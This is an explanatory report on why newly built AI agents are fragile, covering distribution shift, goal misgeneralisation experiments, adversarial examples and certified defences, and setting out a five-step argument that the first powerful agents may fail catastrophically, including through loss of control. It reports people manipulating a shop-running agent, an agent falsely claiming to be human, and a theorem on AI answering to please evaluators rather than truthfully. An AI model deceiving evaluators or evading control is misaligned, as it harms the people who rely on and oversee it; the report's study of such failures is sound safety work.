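# Why new AI agents are hard to make robust, and what that means for catastrophic risk

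## What robustness is, and what the argument claims

A system is robust if it keeps doing what it should when conditions change or when someone searches for inputs that break it. Engineers have long demanded robustness of aircraft, bridges and reactor controls, but the demand is more recent for AI agents. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using what it observes along the way. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still has to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science on AI risks, says unreliability matters more in agents because they act by themselves, so harm may come before anyone can step in.

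Some researchers think that newly built agents are generally fragile. Some of them go much further and conclude that the first very powerful agents will probably fail in ways nobody can undo. That argument depends on several terms that people use loosely, so it helps to define them first with a small example.

### An agent that buys for a shop

Suppose the owner of a small shop has an AI agent do the buying. The agent watches the stock, compares prices, places orders and pays invoices. It does this well for months, until three things go wrong in the autumn. First, its best supplier moves to Sweden and starts quoting prices in kronor. The agent reads the figures as pounds and drops the supplier because it seems far too expensive. Then another supplier's website breaks and shows an error page even when an order has gone through, so the agent orders the same pallet of oat milk three times. Finally,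 a fraudster posing as a supplier writes to say that its bank account has changed. When the agent asks for confirmation, the fraudster forges it.

The good months are evidence of reliability, which is how often a system does what it should under the conditions it was built for. They are much weaker evidence of robustness, which is how well it keeps doing so when conditions change or when something searches for inputs that break it. The kronor and the broken website are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training or testing and those the agent meets in use. The fraudster, by contrast, is what security researchers call an adaptive attacker, because he picks his message for its effect and changes it when it fails.

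These definitions stay close to the standard ones. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the American standards agency's guidance on AI risk, reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness means maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead treat robustness as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. This report keeps the two terms separate because that makes the argument easier to follow.

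The shop has a real counterpart in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic described the agent as close to success in the first phase, which lasted about a month, but it lost money, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Newer models and tools made the shop profitable in a second phase, but The Decoder, in *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, reported that manipulation by people remained a problem. One shop is limited evidence, but in this case the agent got better at trading and people could still trick it.

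### Three kinds of error

L(x) is the agent's error in a situation x, which is 1 if the agent does the wrong thing and 0 if it does the right thing. A situation might be a single invoice and everything else the agent can see when the invoice arrives. The training distribution, P, is the set of situations in the agent's training and how often each one occurs. Three quantities matter.

- E(P) is the average of L(x) over situations drawn from P. This is the ordinary error rate on the sort of thing the agent has seen.
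- E(Q) is the average of L(x) over situations drawn from a different distribution Q, such as next year's invoices.
- W(C) is the worst-case error over a set C of allowed changes. For each situation x from P, an opponent may make any change c in C, and makes the most damaging one. W(C) is the average over x of the largest value that L(c(x)) takes for any c in C.

A made-up case shows how much these quantities can differ for the same agent. Suppose one training invoice in 10,000 came with a forged notice of new bank details, and the agent falls for every forgery but gets everything else right. Then E(P) is only 0.0001. If a gang targets the town's shops the next year and one invoice in twenty carries a forgery, E(Q) is 0.05, five hundred times higher. If a fraudster can attach a forgery to any invoice, W(C) is 1.

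This is because an average weights each weakness by how often it comes up. A rare weakness adds almost nothing to E(P), and one that never comes up in training adds nothing. If a shift changes only one invoice in a hundred, E(Q) can exceed E(P) by at most 0.01. E(Q) is also at most M × E(P), where M is the largest factor by which any situation becomes more common in Q than in P. In the example, M is 500. But if Q includes a situation that P leaves out, such as a price in kronor, M is infinite and this second bound doesn't limit E(Q).

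The reassurance about mild shifts does not extend to worst-case error, because the opponent decides how often the weakness comes up. But an agent with a low worst-case error also has a low average error, as long as C includes the option of changing nothing, because W(C) is then at least as large as E(P).

An error count also treats a wrong payment of four pounds the same as one that empties the account. To capture the difference, L(x) would have to measure money lost instead of whether an error occurred, and one rare situation could then outweigh all the others. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest.

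Their experiments come close to measuring the gap between E(P) and E(Q), with the usual test conditions as P. They ran 15 language models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Then they ran the tasks again with changed data formats, with reworded instructions, and with tool faults that occurred with probability 0.2. The robustness score is accuracy under the altered conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 72 per cent scores 0.8. A mediocre agent can still score 1, for example by getting 40 per cent right both times.

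Most of the models coped well with faults and changed formats but, perhaps surprisingly, many still had trouble when the instructions were reworded. On this evidence, the broken website would cause the shop agent less trouble than reworded instructions if it ran on a current model, though Rabanser and colleagues warn that their alterations cover only part of what agents encounter in practice. They did not test the models against attackers, so W(C) remains open.

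### Competence, aim and instructions

When the shop agent mistakes kronor for pounds, it fails at something it needs to be able to do, which is a failure of competence. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where agents run an online shop for a simulated year, one agent built on Qwen3.7-Max failed in this way when it mistook day 285 for the end of the year. It stopped filling vacant product slots on day 282, with 83 days left, and corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed. An agent can also be competent at each step but not at the whole task. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where agents manage a simulated vending machine, each job is very simple, yet performance often deteriorates over a long run.

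In a failure of aim, the agent skilfully does the wrong thing. Suppose the owner tells the agent to spend as little as possible per item. When coffee gets expensive, the agent finds a wholesaler clearing stock that expires on Friday, bargains him down, arranges quick delivery and fills the storeroom. A more capable agent would have avoided the mix-up over kronor, but here it would only have bought more coffee that would go stale.

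The coffee example also involves a mistake in the specification, meaning the instructions or reward that the designers gave the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) precisely distinguishes such mistakes from problems of robustness. Each of its small worlds is at most ten squares by ten and has two scoring rules: a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that expresses what the designers want. The problem is one of robustness if the two rules are identical and the agent still does badly, and one of specification if the rules differ.

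In one of these worlds, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses one point per step. A box stands in the way, and the quickest route pushes it somewhere the agent can't move it back from. The hidden rule subtracts 5 points if the box is stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner, but the observed reward does not include this penalty. An agent that learns to maximize the observed reward perfectly will therefore get the box stuck. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms that were recent at the time. With some tuning, both collected the observed reward quite well but did poorly by the hidden rule, as expected, because neither had a way to deal with the difference.

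An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its instructions are right. Suppose the developers rewarded the shop agent for buying from approved suppliers, and in training the approved supplier was also the cheapest. An agent that learned "buy from the cheapest" would have received full reward. If a cheaper, unapproved seller later appears, the agent competently buys from it. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. By the test of Leike and colleagues, it is a robustness problem, since the reward matched what the designers wanted. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead lists it among the reasons why robustness is not enough for safety, because an agent can be robustly competent at the wrong thing. The disagreement is over the definition of robustness. If a robust agent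 is one that continues to do *what it should*, the agent that switched to the unapproved seller is not robust, however capable it remains.

People also need to be able to notice failures and intervene. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, describe a failure of assurance as one where people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published their brief, also includes under assurance that operators should be able to analyse and understand the system easily. Poor assurance does not cause the shop agent's first payment to the fraudster, but it allows the agent to go on to make a fortieth.

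A hypothetical case in the same brief shows how the failures combine. A chemical plant installs a controller that learned from millions of hours of operating data. It is highly reliable for months, and the staff come to trust it. Then a windstorm knocks out several sensors, but the controller keeps reporting that all is safe. The operators leave the exhaust vents open, and a cloud of chlorine drifts towards the city. Arnold and Toner reasonably classify this as a robustness failure. But the harm also occurred because the operators had no other way of knowing what was in the air, and after months of reliable service they saw no reason to look for one.

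### What "newly built" adds

Old systems can be fragile too, but with a new one, people also don't know where it is fragile. A shopkeeper who buys an established accounting program benefits from other shops having already run into its faults. A new agent has no such record of use. Even after the shop agent has worked well for months, that record only partly applies if the developer replaces its language model.

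There is also no settled practice for building such agents or for approving them. Aviation regulators work to a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the American nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor may fail. Rabanser and colleagues took their four parts of reliability from industries like these. Engineers can use control theory to validate that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure, but CSET notes that nobody has comparable guarantees for machine learning. Systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and follow no common standard, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it is unclear how far older research on the reliability of conventional software applies to agents built on language models. Existing techniques lower failure rates, but none yet makes agents reliable enough for critical uses.

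Finally, new agents fail in ways that nobody has thought to list. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, for example, once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, which a checklist for shop software would be unlikely to include.

### The argument in five steps

The argument concerns catastrophe, meaning harm on a scale from which society cannot readily recover. Emptying a shop owner's bank account doesn't qualify, even if the owner never recovers. Qi and colleagues instead count any irreversible harm above a chosen threshold, including damage to reputation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the word "existential" for permanent outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a lasting loss of human influence over the future. The definition used here covers those outcomes and also disasters that would take generations to repair.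 One much-discussed way they could happen is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, and some think it implausible.

In plain steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. New agents are fragile. They work under the conditions of their training and testing, and break under some others.
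2. Fragility goes away mostly through failure and repair. Builders discover a weak point because the system fails there, and then they fix it.
3. Powerful agents can do irreversible harm.
4. Some of the conditions that matter cannot be tested beforehand.
5. So the first powerful agents are likely to fail badly.

Steps 1 and 2 describe engineering in general, and the second is a theme of Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogues on computer security. On their own, they predict a series of damaging failures that people can learn from, like those the shop had in the autumn. Step 3 adds that some failures leave nobody able to apply the lesson and make repairs. Step 4 is meant to rule out relying on tests to find those failures first, because some conditions can't be tested. The usual example is an agent having the real means to take control. Testers can imitate this condition, but giving the agent the real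 means would no longer be a test. Writers on the subject call the first occasion when a failure could not be survived or reversed the "first critical try".

The harm could come from an agent's incompetence or from its pursuing the wrong aim, so the conclusion does not depend on malice. These two failures call for different remedies. The conclusion is also a claim about likelihood, which depends heavily on how much fragility remains after people have learned what they can from the failures they survive. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one link in this kind of argument does not automatically support the whole chain. For example, an agent that pays a forged invoice is evidence for step 1 but has no bearing on step 3.

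## Why trained behaviour breaks down in new conditions

Step 1 of the argument is that new agents are fragile. This is because training gives an agent some rule that does well on the training cases, rather than the rule its designers have in mind. A great many different rules usually do well on those cases.

### How training settles on a rule

A neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, computes its outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the outputs with the desired ones and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the average error on the training cases. These adjustments don't depend on what the network would do in any other case.

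Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every invoice that the shop agent might receive, such as whether the supplier is new and whether the amount is above £500. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible invoices. The training data give the right decision (pay, or ask the owner first) for 1,000 of them. Almost 17 million different rules (2^24) fit the data perfectly, because a rule that gets those 1,000 right can make either decision on each of the other 24. For any one of the unseen invoices, half of these rules lead the agent to pay and half lead it to ask, and nothing in the data favours either half.

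Underspecification occurs when several rules fit the training data and objective equally well. Which rule a network learns then depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts with, and partly on inductive bias, according to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). Inductive bias is the tendency of a network design and training method to arrive at some rules more readily than others. No network could generalise without it, but the rule that is easiest to learn may not be the intended one. One form of this problem is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't what makes it right.

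An agent can learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule even when some training examples contradict the shortcut. Suppose the shop agent should ask the owner whenever the bank details on an invoice differ from those on file. The shortcut is to ask whenever the supplier is new. Established suppliers rarely change banks, so the shortcut gives the right decision on 95 per cent of training invoices. Next year a local bank closes, many old suppliers move their accounts, and the shortcut is right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss.

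Training can settle on the shortcut, even though it gets five in a hundred training invoices wrong, because the right rule may be harder to learn. Suppose that comparing account numbers on scanned documents is difficult, and that the agent's best attempt gets 6 per cent of invoices wrong, regardless of who sent them. The shortcut then has the lower error. A network can also keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions in its training data, which reduces the training error to zero but doesn't help with new invoices.

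| What the agent learns | Error on the training invoices | Error on fresh invoices of the same kind, E(P) | Error next year, E(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| The shortcut plus memorised exceptions | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| A clumsy version of the right rule | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A developer who has only this year's invoices will reject the clumsy version, whether they judge it on the training data or on a fresh test. If the shortcut had been right on every invoice this year, even a perfect learner could not have distinguished it from the intended rule.

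### A limit on the damage, for known conditions

There is a mathematical limit on how much worse things can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. They wanted to know when a classifier that learned from one distribution would do well on another. In the notation used so far, and following the version in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021), their result is

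E(Q) ≤ E(P) + D(P, Q) + λ.

D(P, Q) is a distance between the old and new conditions. Any two rules that the classifier could have learned may disagree more often under one condition than the other, and D(P, Q) is the largest such difference across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that any single rule could achieve.

Suppose the shop agent could have learned only the shortcut or a perfect version of the right rule. The two rules disagree on 5 per cent of this year's invoices and 50 per cent of next year's, so D is 0.45. The right rule makes no mistakes in either year, so λ is 0. The limit on the shortcut's error next year is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.5, which is exactly its actual error. A real network could have learned far more than two rules. Comparing more pairs of rules can raise D but never lower it, so the limit is usually well above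 the actual error.

λ covers a different kind of trouble. If the owner starts wanting to approve payments that she used to wave through, the same invoice calls for different decisions in the two years. No single rule suits both, and more training on the old invoices won't help.

The bound is most useful to someone who already has a sample of the new conditions, because the sample gives some idea of D even without the right answers. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes, however, that D can be hard to estimate in practice. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as a term that cannot be estimated, and developers typically assume that it is small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) adds that λ often makes the bound very loose.

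When an agent is deployed in unknown conditions, we have no sample of Q, so we can't estimate either term. We can say only that error will stay low if the future resembles the past in the ways that matter and one rule works well for both, which is true but only common sense.

### What an agent would need to know

The agent would do better if it knew why its shortcut worked. Asking about new suppliers is a good policy because new suppliers come with new bank details. An agent that understood this could work out what to do when an old supplier changes banks, even if it had never seen that happen. It would have a causal model, which describes which things affect which, and how strongly, and predicts what happens when something changes.

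In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to adapt well to a wide enough range of shifts. They represent the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A shift is an intervention on these variables, such as fixing one at a certain value, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent learns which shift has occurred, observes some of the variables and makes a decision. Its regret is how far its decisions fall short, on average, of the best possible ones.

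If the agent has no regret under any of these shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that influences the outcome. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are very finely tuned. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these shifts.

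The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that stocking umbrellas instead of sun cream earns the shop £30 more on a wet day and £10 less on a dry one. Umbrellas are then the better choice when the chance of rain is above 25 per cent. Suppose also that an experimenter can make it rain on some fraction of days, chosen at random, and tells the agent what the fraction is. If a perfect agent switches to umbrellas when the fraction passes one sixth, the experimenter can infer that the natural chance of rain is 10 per cent, because 1/6 + (5/6 × 0.10) = 0.25. Richens and Everitt use many interventions to do the same for every variable that matters.

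This is discouraging for new agents, because recorded data alone usually isn't enough to learn a causal model. Records can show that two things go together without showing which one causes the other. Finding that out generally takes experiments or additional assumptions. An agent can therefore reach a very low E(P) on recorded data without having learned what it would need to handle a wide range of shifts.

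But the theorem applies only under strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and an agent that only has to cope with changes to a few can manage with a less complete model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which leaves out most of what makes agents different from classifiers. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption. A third assumption, that the agent knows which shift has occurred, is less limiting, since unknown shifts are harder to handle and require at least as much knowledge. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent with a causal model could plan when it doesn't know which shift has occurred, by tracking the probability of each of several possible sets of conditions.

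### Right skills, wrong goal

An accurate causal model is useful for any goal, so having one doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. The reward doesn't determine this either if two goals earn the same reward throughout training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, which researchers had been discussing since at least 2016. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. One of the agents was trained on CoinRun, a simple arcade game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the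 coin and ran to the right-hand end.

A program generated varied training levels so that agents would learn general skills, and the agent did learn them. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so training did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

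They found similar failures in other games:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem (89 per cent of 102 trials). Nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape was the point.
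- An agent got rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

The CoinRun agent didn't have one consistent wrong goal. One part of it chose actions, and another estimated how promising each situation was. The estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it every one of the 114 times it got there.

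Langosco and colleagues think agents tend to learn stand-in goals that are easier to learn than the real one or that give more frequent feedback. They also point out that almost every real problem meets the basic conditions for this failure, which are varied training and a stand-in that correlates with the reward. These conditions make the failure possible but don't guarantee it.

Shah and colleagues, who introduced the term goal misgeneralisation, soon found it in other settings. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was getting, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top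 of the map and lost much less reward.

They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its instructions contained ten worked examples of simple sums, each of which required asking the user for two unknown values. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns well. But given 6 + 2, which has none, it would ask "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question.

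Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They are also unsure whether one of their more realistic cases counts. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave advice on shoplifting even though its developers had trained it to be harmless. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice.

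Later work has looked for remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent in situations where it falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This helps because an agent with the wrong goal does especially badly where pursuing that goal doesn't achieve the intended one. Choosing the situations with the lowest scores is less dependable, because some situations offer little reward to any agent.

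In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), including Richens and Everitt, prove a more general result for current systems. Feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if every piece of feedback in training is correct. For example, developers might train an AI to answer questions about the weather from instrument readings, wanting it to report what it believes. An AI that instead gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept earns the same reward, as long as the evaluators are always right. The difference appears only later, when a faulty instrument misleads the evaluators but not the AI. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. Because it concerns only feedback on behaviour, it also doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internal workings.

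Reviews of the field also don't settle how often language-model agents go wrong in this way. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list goal misgeneralisation among the most severe failures of such agents, but the severity rating is their own judgement. Their example of an agent that sends spam to get as many email responses as possible is only an illustration. More direct evidence comes from the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, in which many recent models had trouble with reworded instructions. The models may have partly learned to respond to familiar phrasing, though other explanations are possible.

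### Why agents are hit harder than classifiers

A program that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whether or not it labelled the last one correctly. The shop agent's mistakes, however, affect what it faces next. When it orders three pallets of oat milk by mistake, it must then work with a full storeroom and much less money. If it never faced a full storeroom in training, it is now in unfamiliar conditions that it created itself. The situations an agent meets depend partly on its own rule, so when developers change the rule, they also change the distribution of situations on which they need to judge it.

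An agent can put itself in unfamiliar conditions by succeeding as well as by making mistakes. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent gained points by collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. One agent trained only in episodes of 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes it often destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had practised with the monsters gone, and they switched to apples.

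A second world had no separate training period. The agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its rewards stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it still cut them all down and had no more rewards to learn from.

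Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, give a more formal reason to worry about agents that act in several steps. They compare the best plan for the real world with the plan that looks best to an agent whose picture of the world is distorted. Under their assumptions about the distortions, the two plans are equally good if there is only one step. With two or more steps and at least three possible states, some distortions make a catastrophically bad plan look best. Jin and Lee conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex systems, but their result doesn't show that any particular agent has such a distortion.

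Being able to act also helps an agent, because it can gather information. The shop agent could check the storeroom before ordering, or call a supplier about a strange price. The agent in the forest eventually learned to chop sustainably, as long as the trees could grow back. So the extra danger is greatest when an agent doesn't notice that conditions have changed, or when its first mistake destroys what it needs to recover.

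### What broader training can fix

However, there is good evidence that models that are more accurate before a natural shift (a change that nobody designed to cause failure) are often more accurate after it too. Larger and more broadly trained models have also tended to handle such shifts better. Shah and colleagues, who are not optimistic on this subject, agree that more data, larger models and more computing power can often reduce robustness problems.

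The earlier example suggests why. Training favoured the shortcut because it failed on 5 per cent of training invoices, while the clumsy version of the right rule failed on 6 per cent. If the shortcut had failed on 7 per cent, training would have favoured the clumsy version, and next year's error would have been 6 per cent instead of 50. A small amount of the right variety can make a large difference, as it did with the coins. Broad training also means that fewer conditions are new. If a language model is trained on much of the public web, its training data includes many mentions of kronor, even if the shop has never dealt with them.

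Some networks also learn more than surface patterns. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a small language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This happened even for positions that could not have come up in training.

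This evidence is a strong reason to expect new agents to cope with many ordinary changes, and later agents to cope with more. It is much weaker evidence about rare, high-stakes conditions. As with the forged invoices, a rare weakness hardly affects an average, so an agent with 99 per cent accuracy might be no safer in such a condition than one with 98 per cent. The rising trend is in averages, and researchers could measure it only for shifts they had examples of.

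More variety in training helps only if someone includes the right kind. Shah and colleagues mention features of the world that stay fixed while an agent trains, such as the absence of a major war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. In their hypothetical example, an assistant arranged a woman's dinners with friends before the Covid pandemic. It had learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where she preferred them, but until 2020 both goals led to the same bookings. They suggested measuring how many fixed features cause such failures when they change, and whether larger models do better. Without those measurements, a developer can add training cases only for changes that somebody has thought of, and an opponent can search for others.

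## Why worst cases are much harder than average cases

To lower the worst-case error, a developer has to find and fix even the weaknesses that barely affect the average error, such as mishandling a rare forged invoice.

Ordinary training looks for the network with the lowest average error on the training cases. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the harder problem as

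min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for an input, y for the right answer, and δ for a change to the input from a set S of allowed changes. L measures how badly the network does, and E is the average over cases from the training distribution. An attacker picks the δ that makes L largest for each input, which is the part inside the brackets, and training adjusts θ to make the average of those losses as small as possible. If L counts errors, this average is the worst-case error W(C) from the shop example, with S as the allowed changes.

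Adversarial training tries to solve this problem by repeatedly attacking the network as it learns and training it on the altered inputs. This takes a lot of computing power, and Mądry and colleagues found that the network also has to be much larger than one that only handles ordinary inputs. No one can be sure that the attack has found the worst change, either. For five pictures from each of two collections, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points and reached similar levels of damage each time. That suggests, but doesn't prove, that no nearby change was much worse.

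Their best network for handwritten digits got more than 89 per cent right against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46 per cent. Even a perfect score would cover only the changes in S, which for pictures might be slight changes in brightness. For the shop agent, S would have to include every message a fraudster might think of, and nobody knows how to define such a set.

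### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why deliberately chosen changes to an input can do far more damage than random ones. Suppose a program checks scanned invoices for forgeries. It multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and accepts the invoice if the total is above zero.

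Suppose each of the 10,000 brightness values changes by 0.01. Each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. A sum of n random steps is typically about √n steps in size, so the score moves by about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. An opponent who knows the weights can make every change push the score the same way, moving it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. That is 100 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. With a million inputs, the factor would be 1,000.

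If each brightness value typically varies by about 1 between invoices, independently of the others, then the scores also vary by about 1. The opponent can therefore change an invoice's score by 1.0, about as much as scores typically differ between invoices, by changing each brightness value by a hundredth of its normal variation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple program that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white, choosing the changes to cause errors. People can still read such digits easily. A more complex network misread 89.4 per cent of digits altered in this way. Training such a network with random changes of the same size left its error at 86.2 per cent, while training it on changes chosen to cause errors cut it to 17.9 per cent. Random faults, like those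 in the agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to what an opponent can do.

### Why trained networks have these weaknesses

The invoice checker shows that a large number of inputs can be enough to cause the problem, but researchers disagree about whether this is the main cause in practice. According to *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), the problem depends on whether the boundary between two categories lies close to the data, regardless of the number of inputs. Even with two inputs, many lines can separate the same two categories perfectly, and some pass much closer to the data than others. But Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consistently found that successful attacks became easier to construct as the number of inputs rose. They leave open whether this comes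 from the geometry of the data or from the design of neural networks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute more of the problem to the data. They argue that pictures contain patterns that help predict the right answer, even though a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts well, including these fragile ones, which people may not be able to see.

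In one experiment, they trained a new network only on pictures whose labels looked wrong to a person. For example, they would take a photograph of a dog, alter it imperceptibly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". The new network still did well on unaltered pictures, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about cats. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network.

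These patterns resemble the shortcuts that fail when conditions change, except that they may keep working until someone deliberately reverses them. The evidence for this cause is strong, but Ilyas and colleagues say there may be others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular network rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, it may be hard to remove the fragile patterns without losing useful information.

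Making an agent more robust may also make it less accurate in ordinary cases. Suppose the shop agent can check a payment request by ringing the supplier's number on file, which gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Also considering the request's wording and layout raises that to 99 per cent, but a fraudster can imitate both. Ignoring them would protect the agent from such imitations but lower its ordinary accuracy back to 95 per cent.

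*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that such a trade-off exists in a simplified setting. It also reports that a leading robust method of 2022 classified 84 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, an accuracy that non-robust networks had reached four years earlier. The trade-off isn't universal, though. In one of the digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent.

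Schmidt and colleagues offered another explanation, a theoretical model in which learning a robust rule takes more data than learning an accurate one. Ilyas and colleagues say that such theories often don't fully capture what happens in practice, but they don't rule this one out. The explanations are compatible and several may be right, but none of them shows where a particular agent's weak points are.

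### What a certificate guarantees

For the invoice checker, we can prove that an attack will fail. The sizes of its 10,000 weights add up to 100, so changing each brightness value by at most 0.001 can move the score by at most 0.1. If an invoice scores 0.5, no attack that changes each value by less than 0.005 can get the program to reject it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Certified defences provide proofs of this kind for neural networks, where the calculation is much harder. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the network gets right and for which there is a proof that no change to the input up to a given size would alter the answer.

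These proofs cover only very small changes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that DensePure, a leading method in early 2023, had a certified accuracy of 77.8 per cent on ImageNet photographs for the smallest changes quoted. For changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see, it was 54.6 per cent. The best ordinary network at the time classified 91.0 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly. Newer methods may do better, but they would still have to specify which changes the proof covers.

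That is a serious limitation for agents. A certificate for small changes in brightness doesn't cover a rotated picture, and a forged letter can differ from a genuine one by whole paragraphs. According to the same essay, in 2023 there was no effective defence against unrestricted attacks outside toy problems.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

These weaknesses might disappear if AI systems became capable enough. The board game Go is a favourable test of this idea because the best programs are far better than any person, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent.

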